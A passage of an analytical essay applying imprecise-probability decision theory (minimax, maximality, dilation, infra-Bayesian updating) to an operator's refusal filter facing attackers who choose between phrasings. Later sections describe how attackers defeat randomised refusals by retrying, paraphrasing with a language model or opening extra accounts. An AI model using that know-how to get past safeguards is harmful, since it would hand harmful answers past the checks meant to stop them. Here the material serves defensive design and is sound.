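- *Interval dominance*: drop d if some other policy e has max_p E_p(e) < min_p E_p(d), so that e at its worst is still better than d at its best.

E-admissibility is the core of Isaac Levi's decision theory. Levi thought it could be rational to make no determinate probability judgement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* quotes him as saying that this can come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't warrant one. Maximality is the rule of Peter Walley, whose 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, did much to give the field its name.

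E-admissibility keeps every policy that has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the credal set. Maximality drops a policy only if a single alternative has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, proves that every E-admissible option is maximal and that every maximal option survives interval dominance. The minimax option is also maximal, but it may not be E-admissible.

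One of his examples shows how this can happen. A coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%, and the options include three bets:

- 4 on tails and nothing on heads
- 3 on heads and 2 on tails
- 2.35 either way

The sure 2.35 has the best worst case, since the other two bets could be worth as little as 1.2 and 2.28 on average. But no member of the committee would choose it, because at every probability of heads one of the other bets is worth at least 2.4. Randomising removes this conflict, because taking the tails bet with probability 20% and the "3 or 2" bet with probability 80% gives an average of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands.

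### What they recommend

The last row of this table is a randomised policy, which minimax regret selects.

| Policy | Expected loss | Worst expected loss | Largest regret | Values of θ where it is best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer both | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.302 | none |
| Refuse A, answer B | 0.792 + 1.5θ | 2.292 | 2.094 | up to 0.132 |
| Answer A, refuse B | 1.698 − 1.5θ | 1.698 | 0.906 | 0.472 and above |
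| Refuse both | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.792 | 0.132 to 0.472 |
| Refuse all of B and 60.4% of A | 1.270 − 0.594θ | 1.270 | 0.478 | 0.472 only (a tie) |

Minimax over the set leads to refusing both phrasings, as the previous section showed. When θ is unrestricted, attackers can move freely between A and B, so a cautious operator can learn nothing reliable from the phrasing. The minimax policy is to refuse everything when L is above 99 and to answer everything when L is below 99.

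Of the four simple policies, refusing both also has the lowest maximum regret, but randomising does much better. Suppose the operator refuses all of B and refuses A with probability a. The maximum regret occurs at one end of the range of θ. If every attacker uses A, the regret is 0.906 − 0.708a, and if every attacker uses B, it is 0.792a. Raising a lowers the first and raises the second, so the maximum is smallest when they are equal, at a = 0.604, and both are then 0.478. Refusing less of B would increase the maximum regret.

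E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance all drop "answer both", because refusing both loses 0.51 less at every θ. They keep the other three simple policies. The rules agree here because refusing both, the policy that eliminates "answer both", has the same loss at every θ.

Interval dominance and maximality can give different results when randomised policies are allowed. Suppose a policy refuses 90% of A and 95% of B. If all the attackers use B, it loses 0.976, which is slightly better than 0.99, so interval dominance doesn't rule it out. But refusing 95% of A and all of B loses 0.0255 less whatever θ is, so maximality rules out the first policy. As Troffaes notes, maximality and E-admissibility coincide once randomised options are available. Interval dominance arguably leaves too many options, but it needs less computation because it involves evaluating each option separately instead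 of comparing every pair.

An operator applying E-admissibility could also go wrong by checking only the extreme cases, θ = 0 and θ = 1. Refusing both is best when θ is between 0.132 and 0.472, but not at either extreme, so the operator would wrongly conclude that it is never best. Troffaes (2024), in *Decisions*, gives a similar example in which a company chooses between new machinery, overtime and doing nothing. Overtime is best in the middle of the range of probabilities for higher demand, but not at either end.

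So it matters that the credal set is convex, meaning that it contains the averages of its members. If the committee had only two members, one certain that all attackers use A and the other certain that they all use B, neither would vote to refuse everything. Levi included the averages because he saw them as potential resolutions of the conflict between the members. His argument for this is less than clear, according to the encyclopedia. In the refusal problem the averages have a more concrete meaning, since some attackers could be using A while others use B.

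### Regret against attackers who respond

The minimax-regret policy answers 39.6% of harmful requests in A and none in B. Attackers who notice this will use A, and the loss will be 1.270, more than a quarter above the loss from refusing everything. The policy beats refusing everything only if θ is above 0.472, which requires many attackers to keep using B even though it never works.

Regret penalises the operator for missing opportunities that attackers would never have offered. Refusing both has a regret of 0.792 because answering A and refusing B would lose only 0.198 if every attacker used B. But if the operator answered A and refused B, attackers would use A. Troffaes explicitly assumes, for the rules he compares, that the uncertain outcome does not depend on the decision.

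The repair from the previous section works here too. Let the unknown state be the kind of attacker the operator faces. One kind ignores the policy and keeps θ at 0.1, and the other uses whichever phrasing gets more answers. No policy can do better than 0.99 against the responsive kind. If the operator knows nothing about how likely each kind is, minimax regret now leads to refusing all of A and 96.4% of B. The three eliminating rules now also drop "answer A, refuse B".

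Minimax over the set doesn't need this repair, because refusing both loses 0.99 at every θ, whether θ is a fact about the world or an adversary's response to the policy.

### How much the width of the set matters

An operator who allows θ to be anywhere from 0 to 1 ignores all the past data. A narrower set would make some use of them. Suppose the operator is sure only that θ is below some upper limit.

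| Upper limit on θ | Minimax | Minimax regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | refuse A, answer B | refuse A, answer B |
| 0.20 | refuse both | refuse all of A and 34% of B |
| 0.40 | refuse both | refuse all of A and 67% of B |
| 0.60 | refuse both | refuse all of A and 99% of B |
| 1 | refuse both | refuse all of B and 60% of A |

If the upper limit u on θ is at most 0.132, minimax gives the same decisions as the single prior. If u is higher, an operator using minimax refuses everything. Minimax regret changes more gradually. For u between 0.132 and 0.472, an operator using it refuses B with probability 1 − 0.132/u. Once u exceeds 0.604, more uncertainty about θ oddly makes that operator answer *more* of the requests in A.

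The operator from the first section put θ between 0.05 and 0.40. For that operator, the three eliminating rules leave only the decision about B open, as the harm scores did. Troffaes counts it as an advantage that these rules never keep more options when the set of probabilities shrinks. Minimax usually selects a single option even when the decision maker knows nothing.

In this example, refusing both loses only 0.048 more per request than the single-prior policy if θ really is 0.1. If every attacker moves to B, it loses 1.302 less, a difference 27 times as large. The 3.6% in the earlier sections is 0.048/(0.048 + 1.302), rounded.

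However, the average does not show who is made worse off. Out of 10,000 requests, the operator refuses another 1,980 harmless ones to avoid 10 harmful answers. The resulting policy refuses everyone, which has the same effect as turning the system off. If that is unacceptable, L = 150 may be the wrong value, or the loss function may be wrong to treat refusing the last user as no worse than refusing the first. It would make more sense to correct whichever is wrong than to change the decision rule.

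### Why prefer the best worst case

There is a formal argument for judging a policy only by its worst case, even though the rule can look timid. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed that the rule follows from a short list of conditions on preferences, much as expected utility follows from Savage's. Their motivating example is a two-urn version of Ellsberg's problem, in which people again prefer to bet at known odds.

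An act, in their framework, assigns a lottery over outcomes to each state of the world. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which a journal published in 1989, impose these conditions:

- *Weak order*: the decision maker can compare any two acts, and the preferences are transitive.
- *Continuity*: if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g, and some other mixture of them is worse.
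- *Monotonicity*: an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- *Certainty independence*: if f is better than g, this stays true when the decision maker mixes both, in the same proportion, with an act that gives the same lottery in every state.
- *Uncertainty aversion*: if f and g are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.

They prove that someone's preferences meet these conditions exactly when there is a utility function and a closed convex set of probability distributions such that the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. Unless the person is indifferent between all acts, the preferences determine the set uniquely.

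The last two conditions replace the usual independence axiom, which allows mixing with any act. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the usual axiom ignores hedging. Suppose θ lies between 0.1 and 0.504. Refusing only A and refusing only B then have the same worst expected loss, 1.548. An operator who tosses a coin to choose between them has an expected loss of 1.245 whatever θ is, because any change in θ raises one policy's expected loss by as much as it lowers the other's. The coin toss is therefore better for an operator who judges policies by their worst expected loss, but an expected-utility maximiser who found the two policies equally good would see no benefit in it. Mixing with an act that has the same outcome in every state provides no such hedge, so independence can still hold for those mixtures.

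So minimax keeps Savage's requirement of a complete ranking and weakens independence. E-admissibility and maximality give up the complete ranking.

Gilboa and Schmeidler offer two interpretations of the set. It can represent the beliefs of someone who has too little information to form one prior, or it can be the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem. Under the second interpretation, which fits the operator's problem better, their theorem supports Wald's minimax rule. Neither interpretation helps the operator choose the set, because the theorem starts from preferences the operator already has.

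They also point out that their result concerns minimax loss, not Savage's minimax regret rule. Minimax regret can rank two policies differently depending on which other policies are available. If the operator can't randomise and all four simple policies are available, minimax regret selects "refuse both", with a largest regret of 0.792, over "answer A, refuse B", with 0.906. Removing "refuse A, answer B", which the operator wasn't going to choose anyway, lowers the largest regret of "answer A, refuse B" to 0.708, so minimax regret selects that policy instead.

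### Lower and upper probabilities as prices

Walley's theory defines credal sets in terms of bets. The lower probability of an event is the highest price at which you would buy a bet that pays 1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which you would sell one. Suppose an operator's harm score for phrasing B lies between 0.25% and 1.98%. The operator would pay up to $0.25 for a bet that pays $100 if a request in B is harmful, would sell the same bet for $1.98 or more, and would not trade at prices in between. De Finetti's bettor has to name one price and let the other person choose whether to buy or sell, even if that person knows more.

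Dealers in financial markets also buy at one price, the bid, and sell at a higher one, the ask. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, model a dealer who is risk-neutral, has no transaction costs and makes no profit on average. The gap between the two prices remains because some customers know more than the dealer.

Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth $100 or nothing. One trader in ten knows which, and the others buy or sell at random. The next order then has a 55% chance of being a buy if the asset is worth $100, and a 45% chance if it is worth nothing. So the asset is worth $55 on average when someone wants to buy it, and $45 when someone wants to sell. A dealer who traded at $50 either way would lose $5 per trade on average, and could avoid the loss by buying at $45 and selling at $55.

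A forum post, *Imprecise Probability I*, interprets imprecision in general this way and treats the gap between lower and upper probability as a measure of how adversarial a situation is. In one of its examples, the gap between bid and ask prices widens before a company's earnings call because traders expect some people to have new private information. Another example is an opponent who reports an event if it happens and otherwise stays silent.

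This reading suits the refusal problem in one respect, because attackers who move to B are like traders who know a quoted price is wrong.

But the dealer in the example has a single prior. The gap between the dealer's buying and selling prices comes from conditioning on the fact that someone wants to trade, which any Bayesian would do. Morris, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, asks how much of people's apparent aversion to unknown odds comes from this. He shows that if two people start with different beliefs and each has private information, each will refuse to bet either way over a range of odds. So such a gap isn't evidence that somebody's beliefs are imprecise. The example also brings back the Bayesian reply from the previous section, because the dealer has to know that one trader in ten is informed. A credal set is most useful to an operator who can't estimate that share.

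The analogy is also limited because a dealer who doesn't like the odds can decline to trade without loss, while an operator who refuses a request incurs a loss of 1 whenever the person asking is harmless. Refusing when the intervals are wide can therefore still cause losses.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person never has imprecise probabilities, because no acceptable rule connects such probabilities to action. Let H be some proposition, such as that it will rain tomorrow. You learn in advance that someone will offer you two bets, one immediately after the other:

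- a bet against H, which loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false
- a bet on H, which wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so it would be irrational to turn both down. Someone with a precise probability never turns both down, because the bet against H is attractive whenever the probability of H is below 60%, and the bet on H is attractive whenever that probability is above 40%. Suppose instead that your probability for H is the whole interval from 10% to 80%. Each bet looks good under some of these values and bad under others. E-admissibility and maximality therefore let you decline either bet when it is offered, so you can end up declining both and gaining nothing.

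Elga considers several ways to avoid this problem. You could bet as if your probability were the midpoint, 45%, but then your evidence would determine exact betting odds, and it is hard to see why it couldn't also determine an exact probability. You could narrow your interval to between 60% and 80% after declining the bet against H, but that means changing your mind about the rain without new evidence about it. You could plan to take the bet on H if you decline the other one. Elga replies that someone who cares only about money has no reason to keep such a plan, since the bet on H pays the same whatever happened earlier. For the same reason, he rejects a rule that judges the two choices as a sequence.

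The argument fails against the worst-case rule. Sahlin and Weirich's *Unsharp sharpness* defended the rule on this point, and Elga conceded it in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), which also credits Teddy Seidenfeld. Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (2016) works through the numbers. If you have taken the bet against H, taking the other bet as well guarantees $5, while declining it leaves a worst expected result of −$5, so you take it. If you declined the bet against H, taking the other bet has a worst expected result of −$7.50, so you decline again. Because you can foresee this at the start, your first choice is between $5 and nothing, and you take the first bet.

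Elga's remaining complaint is that the worst-case rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, a problem that arises when they update a credal set on new evidence.

Mahtani points out that the permissive rules can't use the same defence, because it requires you to predict your own later choice, and you can't do that if the rule permits both options. She also argues that people with imprecise probabilities will bet in unstable and unpredictable ways, which would undermine the defence for other rules too. She thinks there may be an answer to this, but one with significant drawbacks. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, proposes a rule that handles Elga's bets, then presents a more elaborate sequence that is harder to handle.

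A version of the same problem arises in the running example. When θ can be anything, the harm score lies between 0% and 1.25% for A, and between 0% and 4.8% for B. Both intervals contain the threshold of 0.66%, so an operator who applies E-admissibility to each phrasing separately may answer A and may also answer B. But "answer both" is the only simple policy that all three eliminating rules drop, because at every θ it loses 0.51 more than refusing both. Like Elga's bettor, the operator can make two choices that are each permissible but can't be defended together.

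The remedy is to apply the rule to whole policies, as in the table. Elga rejects this kind of planning because a person who reconsiders before each bet finds no reason to keep the plan. His objection is weaker for a refusal filter, because the operator decides how to handle both phrasings at once and the software then carries out that decision without reconsidering it. The objection would be strong again if the operator recomputed the decision for each request as it arrived.

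### Arbitrary boundaries and undecided cases

The first section raised the complaint that the boundaries of a credal set are hard to justify. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay defending imprecise beliefs, concedes that setting exact boundaries involves arbitrary choices but argues that setting a precise probability involves more of them.

The reply is stronger in the running example, at least for minimax, because the minimax policy is the same whether the upper limit is 0.40, 0.45 or even 0.90. The operator only has to decide whether more than 13.2% of harmful requests could use B, which is far easier than estimating θ when attackers can switch at will.

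Near 0.132, a tiny change in the limit decides whether 1,980 harmless users in every 10,000 requests get an answer. A single prior produces the same abrupt change at the same point, so an operator who raises the estimate of θ from 0.13 to 0.14 also switches from answering B to refusing it. Minimax regret avoids the abrupt change but makes the refusal rate depend on the limit almost everywhere, so an operator who uses it has to justify its exact value.

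Maximality's indecision is harder to justify. With θ unrestricted, it keeps "refuse A, answer B" because that policy does better than refusing both when θ is below 0.132. Over the other 87% of the range the policy does worse, and it can lose an extra 1.302 there, while its gain is never more than 0.198. These losses don't affect the result, because one favourable value of θ is enough to keep a policy, however implausible that value is compared with the rest of the set.

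Defenders of maximality see some value in its leaving several options open. According to *Should you go with your best guess?*, the decision maker can then choose among them on other moral grounds, such as constraints on how to treat people. For example, an operator might hold that a public service shouldn't turn everybody away. On this view, maximality is right to leave the choice open because expected losses don't settle it.

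That may describe the operator's state of mind well, but the filter still has to answer or refuse each request, so somebody has to choose a tie-break. Levi's own theory adds conditions that depend on the decision maker's values. An operator who breaks the tie by the worst case refuses both A and B. One who uses the best case answers A and refuses B, which could lose as little as 0.198. One who uses the best guess, θ = 0.1, refuses A and answers B, and that policy loses 2.292 when the attackers adapt.

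## How the right policy depends on who moves first

An operator can apply the minimax rule by choosing a whole policy in advance, as in the comparison above, or by waiting for a request, updating the credal set on its phrasing, and then guarding against the worst case that remains. With a single prior, the two procedures always agree. With L = 150 and θ anywhere from 0 to 1, they almost agree. An operator who plans in advance refuses everything and loses 0.99, while one who updates first refuses each request with probability 150/151 and loses 0.993. With a lower L, the procedures differ more, and the operator who waits does worse despite having more information.

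### More information and a worse policy

Suppose a harmful answer is only 50 times as bad as a false refusal, so the threshold is 1/51, or 1.96%. Under every distribution in the credal set, 1% of requests are harmful. An operator who plans in advance will answer everything, which loses 0.5 whatever θ is.

An operator who waits has to use the updated intervals, which still run from 0% to 1.25% for A and from 0% to 4.81% for B.

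The probability of harm was exactly 1% before the phrasing arrived, and any phrasing makes it less precise. This is called *dilation*. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2007) repeats a simple example of Walley's. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is 1/2. After you see the first toss, it could be anything from 0 to 1, because you don't know whether the second toss tends to copy the first or reverse it.

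Dilation can be perfectly reasonable as a description of what you know. The trouble starts when the operator applies minimax to the wider interval. The whole interval for A is below the threshold, so the operator answers A. The interval for B contains the threshold. If the operator refuses B with probability r and the harm score is p, the expected loss is

r(1 − p) + 50p(1 − r).

At r = 50/51 this equals 0.98 for every p, and any other r does worse at one end of the interval. So the operator refuses B 50 times out of 51.

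| Policy | Expected loss | Worst expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer both | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer A, refuse B 50 times in 51 | 0.694 − 0.490θ | 0.694 |
| Refuse both | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Attackers who notice this use A. Out of 10,000 requests, the operator now refuses about 1,941 harmless ones and still answers all 100 harmful ones. Answering everything would have let through the same 100 without refusing any harmless requests.

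Decision theorists call this *time inconsistency*, because the policy that is best before the observation is no longer best afterwards, and the operator can predict the change. Elga's remaining objection to the worst-case rule comes from this inconsistency. An operator that knows it will decide this way, and judges the result in advance by its worst case, should be willing to accept a loss of up to 0.194 per request to hide the phrasing from its own filter.

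### Two games against a bookie

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, trace the conflict to an ambiguity about the opponent. They imagine an agent playing against a bookie who picks a distribution from the credal set and gains whatever the agent loses. The agent always sees the observation before acting. What differs is when the bookie picks:

- before the observation, which chance then produces from the chosen distribution
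- after the observation, from the distributions that allow it

They prove that planning in advance gives the agent's equilibrium strategy against a bookie who picks before the observation, while updating every member of the set and then applying minimax gives the equilibrium strategy against a bookie who picks afterwards. Each procedure is consistent within its own game. Information can leave the agent worse off in the second game because the bookie also sees the observation and sometimes benefits from it more than the agent does.

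In one example, an event has probability 2/3, and the agent must predict whether it happens after seeing a signal whose relation to the event is completely unknown. The best plan the agent can make beforehand is to ignore the signal and predict the event, which is wrong a third of the time. Once the agent sees the signal, the probability of the event could be anything, so an agent who applies minimax at that point tosses a fair coin and is wrong half the time.

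Attackers in the running example are like the early bookie. They choose their phrasing before the filter sees it, and they make up 1% of the traffic, so every harmful request in B is one fewer in A. It doesn't matter whether they know the policy, because its worst-case guarantee covers every θ they could choose. The late bookie could wait for a request in B and make it harmful with probability 4.81%, or wait for one in A and make it harmful with probability 1.25%. Doing both would make about 2% of all requests harmful, twice the actual 1%.

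### Rectangular sets

A set that does allow both at once is called *rectangular*. One can build a distribution by taking the probabilities of the observations (here, how often each phrasing arrives) from any one member of a credal set, and the updated probabilities after each observation from any member, not necessarily the same one each time. The set is rectangular if it already contains every distribution built this way. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced the general form of this condition in 2003.

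Grünwald and Halpern prove that with a rectangular set, updating every member and then applying minimax gives a policy that is also minimax in advance. The reverse holds if every member gives every observation a positive probability. This is because the worst member after observing A and the worst member after observing B can be combined into a single distribution that is already in the set, so guarding against each separately is the same as guarding against both together.

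The set in the running example isn't rectangular, but adding the missing combinations makes it so. The worst expected loss from answering everything then rises from 0.5 to 0.994, because nearly 2% of requests could be harmful. The minimax policy is now to answer A and refuse B 50 times in 51, which has a worst expected loss of 0.698. So an operator who updates first plans for about twice as many attackers as exist.

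That might be sensible if the operator doesn't know that 1% of requests are harmful. Attackers who use software can send more requests, and they can fill A and B at the same time. But an operator worried about this should include it in the credal set from the beginning, where it would also change the advance plan, instead of introducing it only at the update.

Epstein and Schneider studied a related property, *dynamic consistency*, which requires that anyone who would prefer one policy to another after every possible observation also prefer it beforehand. The running example violates this. After A, the two policies do the same thing. After B, refusing 50 times in 51 has a worst loss of 0.98, against 2.40 for answering. The operator therefore never prefers "answer both" after an observation, but does prefer it beforehand. Epstein and Schneider showed that minimax with a rectangular set avoids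 such reversals if every observation is possible under every member of the set. They also showed that anyone whose preferences are dynamically consistent can be described as using minimax with a rectangular set.

### When to ignore the phrasing

Grünwald and Halpern also give a sufficient condition for some minimax policy to treat all observations alike. For every overall probability of harm that the credal set allows, the set must contain a distribution with that probability under which the observation carries no information about harm.

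In the running example, harmful and harmless requests use B equally often when θ = 0.2, so the phrasing carries no information. When L = 50, every policy therefore loses at least 0.5 at θ = 0.2. Answering everything loses exactly 0.5 at every θ, so it is minimax, meaning that no policy has a better worst case.

The operator who put θ between 0.05 and 0.40 should therefore also ignore the phrasing, even though that interval looks fairly informative. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With L = 150 and an upper limit of 0.15 on θ, the set doesn't contain 0.2, but minimax still refuses everything.

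Calibration also favors ignoring the phrasing in this example. Grünwald and Halpern extend calibration to sets of probabilities, and call a calibrated update rule *sharply calibrated* if no other calibrated rule always gives a set at least as narrow and sometimes gives a narrower one. Ignoring the phrasing gives every request a harm score of 1%, which is calibrated here and lies inside both of the intervals that ordinary updating gives. So ignoring the phrasing is sharply calibrated in this example, and ordinary updating is not. They also prove that ordinary updating is sharply calibrated if the initial set of probabilities is convex and rectangular.

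Sometimes neither ignoring the observation nor updating on it gives the best plan. Grünwald and Halpern show this with the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch. They add a small penalty ε for switching, but the best plan is still to switch every time. A contestant who ignores what the host did will stay, to avoid the penalty. One who updates the whole set of probabilities will switch with probability 1/(2 + ε), or slightly less than half the time, because the host may have had any rule for choosing between two goats. An operator with a more complicated filter can't assume that these two shortcuts are the only options.

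### Keeping the plan and the action together

A filter has to act on one request at a time, so the operator needs a way to make it follow the plan. The simplest way is to compute the plan once and store it as a table of refusal probabilities. This is easy for two phrasings but not for every possible request.

Grünwald and Halpern point out that the filter can instead update a single distribution, the least favourable one, in the ordinary way, because the planned minimax policy is always a best reply to it. With L = 50, every θ up to about 0.4 is least favourable, so the original estimate of θ = 0.1, which failed badly at L = 150, gives the minimax policy here. If several policies are equally good against the least favourable distribution, though, the filter also needs a rule for which one to use.

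*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, keeps the whole set but changes the update. As Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe it, each member of the set consists of a probability measure together with a number called an offset. When an observation arrives, the update does two things to every member:

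- it restricts the measure to what the agent observed
- it adds to the offset the expected value, under that member, of everything the observation ruled out

The agent then evaluates each option under every member of the set, including the offset, and ranks the options by their worst results. A final rescaling, the same for the whole set, doesn't change which option ranks best.

Suppose a request arrives in B, with L = 50, and the plan is to answer requests in A. For each θ, the branch that didn't happen has an expected loss of 0.5(1 − θ), which becomes the offset. If the operator refuses B with probability r, the total is

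0.198r + 0.5θ(1 − r) + 0.5(1 − θ) = 0.5 + r(0.198 − 0.5θ).

The worst case is θ = 0, where the total is 0.5 + 0.198r, so the operator should set r to 0 and answer, as the plan required. Without the offset, the worst case would be θ = 1 whenever the operator answers B, and refusing would look better. The offset prevents this because it is zero for a member that puts all the attackers in B, and therefore none in A, but 0.5 for a member that puts none in B.

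With a single prior, the offset is the same for every option, so it does not affect the comparison, and the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating. The method also requires fairly little computation, because the update is linear and the agent only has to track the extreme members of the set, here θ = 0 and θ = 1.

The update depends on what the agent would have done in the other branch. If the operator had planned to refuse A, the offset would be 0.792 for every θ, and the best response to B would be to refuse it too. This policy of refusing everything is consistent but loses 0.99 instead of 0.5. So the operator still has to find a good plan by comparing whole policies, and the update only ensures that the filter follows it.

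Someone who agrees with Elga could object that a branch that didn't happen should no longer matter. But a filter still faces that branch, because other requests keep arriving in A, including any harmful ones that didn't come in B.

### When randomising helps

The policies in this section so far have randomised only as an accidental result of updating at the wrong time. A defender might also randomise on purpose, so that attackers can't predict which requests will get answers.

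In the running example, this does not improve the worst case if attackers can move freely, because the minimax policy is then to refuse everything or answer everything, depending on L.

Game-theoretic work on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier) seems at first to disagree. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Half of the inputs are labelled negative and sit at 0 on a line. The other half are labelled positive and sit at −1 or +1 with equal probability. An attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier calls an input positive only if it is below −1/2, and the other only if it is above 1/2. Used alone, either classifier is wrong every time against the attacker. If the defender tosses a coin between them, the attacker can move a negative input to −1 or to +1 but not to both,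 so the attack on it works half the time and the overall error rate falls to 3/4.

But a classifier that calls everything negative would be wrong only half the time, whatever the attacker did. Randomising helps in the example because the defender has only those two classifiers to choose from. According to *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026), some deterministic classifier is always optimal when there are two classes and the defender can choose any classifier. With three classes, a randomised classifier can do better than any deterministic one. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker can move inputs from all three classes to the same point, where the classifier does best by guessing each class a third of the time. A system that sorts requests into three or more categories might therefore benefit from randomising even when one that only separates harmful from harmless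 would not.

Meunier and colleagues' main theorem extends von Neumann's minimax theorem to this kind of game, even with infinitely many possible inputs. If both sides can randomise, the defender loses at most an arbitrarily small amount by committing first.

Randomising can also help when the attacker is penalised for each input changed, or for the size of the changes. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) study this case in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They prove that no pair of deterministic strategies is in equilibrium, and that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture of two classifiers does better. The mixture uses the original classifier most of the time, and otherwise uses a second one that is the best reply to the best attack on the first.

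A version of the running example with L = 150 has the same structure. Suppose nine attackers in ten naturally use A, and attackers switch phrasing only if doing so raises their chance of an answer by more than 20 percentage points. If the operator refuses everything, no one switches, so θ stays at 0.1 and the operator would do better to answer B. But if it answers B, the attackers using A all switch to B. The operator can avoid this cycle by refusing all of A and 80% of B. Switching then gains an attacker exactly 20 points, which isn't enough, and the expected loss is 0.980 instead of 0.99 because the operator serves a few harmless users in B.

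Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, study people who alter their features to get a favourable decision, and give sufficient conditions for randomising to be strictly better. The conditions are that even the best deterministic classifier makes some errors, and that at least two classifiers tie for best, with no single alteration being a best response to both. An optimal randomised classifier is never worse than an optimal deterministic one, since the defender can put all the probability on one classifier. In both papers the defender makes a fresh draw for each prediction.

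A defender can keep the attacker uncertain by randomising the threshold. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) derives an optimal defence that does this by drawing at random from a family of threshold classifiers.

The experimental case for randomising was weaker than it first appeared. Pinot and colleagues reported that a mixture of two neural networks classified 55% of attacked images correctly, against 42% for a single network trained on attacked images. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the test attack was flawed because it followed the average loss of the two networks, which amounts to attacking a blended network that the defender never uses. It can fail to fool either network, even when fooling just one would halve the accuracy. They designed an attack that targets the networks one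 at a time, and the mixture did worse against it than the single network did. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees that a better mixture exists but not that this training method finds it.

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that a randomized mixture of classifiers never has a higher error rate under attack than its worst member, while a deterministic combination can do worse than all of its members. But this limit on the mixture's error rate applies to a single attempt.

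### What retries do to a random refusal

An attacker who can try again effectively moves after the draw, because each refusal reveals how it came out. The minimax-regret policy for L = 150 answered 39.6% of requests in A. If the draws are independent, an attacker who sends the same request five times gets at least one answer with probability

1 − 0.604⁵ = 0.92.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "nag factor", after research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it. The attacker can keep submitting the same input and only needs to learn whether the last attempt worked.

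Retries also undo the small gain from attackers' reluctance to change phrasing. If the operator answers 20% of B, an attacker who switches to B and tries five times gets an answer 67% of the time, so switching is well worth the effort. If every attacker does this, and we count each attacker once, the loss is 1.96, about twice the loss from refusing everything.

Partial refusal becomes worse than answering everything or refusing everything if attackers retry and harmless users mostly ask once. At L = 99, answering everything, refusing everything and refusing a random half of requests each lose 0.99 when nobody retries. If attackers get five tries, the random policy loses 1.45, because it still turns away half of the harmless users but stops only 3% of the attackers.

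An obvious response is to reuse the same random draw. Lucas and colleagues did this for three randomised image defences by using the same noise for every prediction. Two were about as robust as before under a standard attack. The third, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, fell from 88% accuracy to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but matched its original accuracy when it alternated among three patterns. They conclude that most of the protection came from other parts of the defences.

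*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes making a random classifier deterministic by taking several draws from it in advance and using their majority vote. It proves that with enough draws, the deterministic classifier does about as well against attacks as the random one. This works if the randomness is noise around a right answer, but it doesn't preserve a deliberate mixture. If a policy answers 39.6% of the time, a majority vote over its draws would nearly always refuse.

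The operator could keep the mixture by making one draw and reusing it for related requests. This helps less if an attacker can easily get another draw.

| The system makes one draw for each | To get another draw, an attacker has to |
| --- | --- |
| request | send it again |
| wording | paraphrase it |
| account and topic | open another account or disguise the topic |
| topic | disguise the topic |

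Reusing the same draw whenever a wording is repeated is little better than drawing afresh each time, because a language model can produce five paraphrases in seconds, which again gives the attacker a 92% chance of getting through. With one draw for each account and topic, an attacker with one account has a 39.6% chance of getting through, however often they ask. Five accounts raise the chance to 92% again, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open accounts. Attackers can also share answers, so only one of them needs a lucky draw.

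Drawing once for each topic removes the benefit of extra accounts, but it turns the policy into a fixed list of open and closed topics. Someone who wants a particular piece of information may find it permanently closed. Someone who would be satisfied with any of several harmful answers can look for an open topic and tell everyone else about it.

Reusing draws also concentrates false refusals on some harmless users. With fresh draws, a harmless user who is refused can ask again. With one draw per account and topic, about 60% of the harmless users who ask about a topic in phrasing A will never get an answer, while the rest always will. The average loss from a first request is the same, but this difference in treatment would be hard to explain to the users affected.

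An operator who can't tie the draw to anything hard to obtain could lower the answer rate instead. Answering only 9.6% of requests in A would keep an attacker's total chance over five attempts at 39.6%. But the system would then refuse nine in ten harmless users on their first attempt, and an attacker who tried 20 times would still have an 87% chance of getting an answer.

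## Minimax tests when part of the traffic is hostile

In the running example, attackers made up a known 1% of the traffic and had two phrasings to choose from. A real system receives millions of different requests, and its operator may know only that past traffic is a good guide to most of them and that the rest, a share ε, could be anything.

### A rare request and a few attackers

Let P be the reference distribution, which the operator estimates from past requests and the harm that answers to them led to. The *contamination set* contains every mixture

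(1 − ε)P + εQ,

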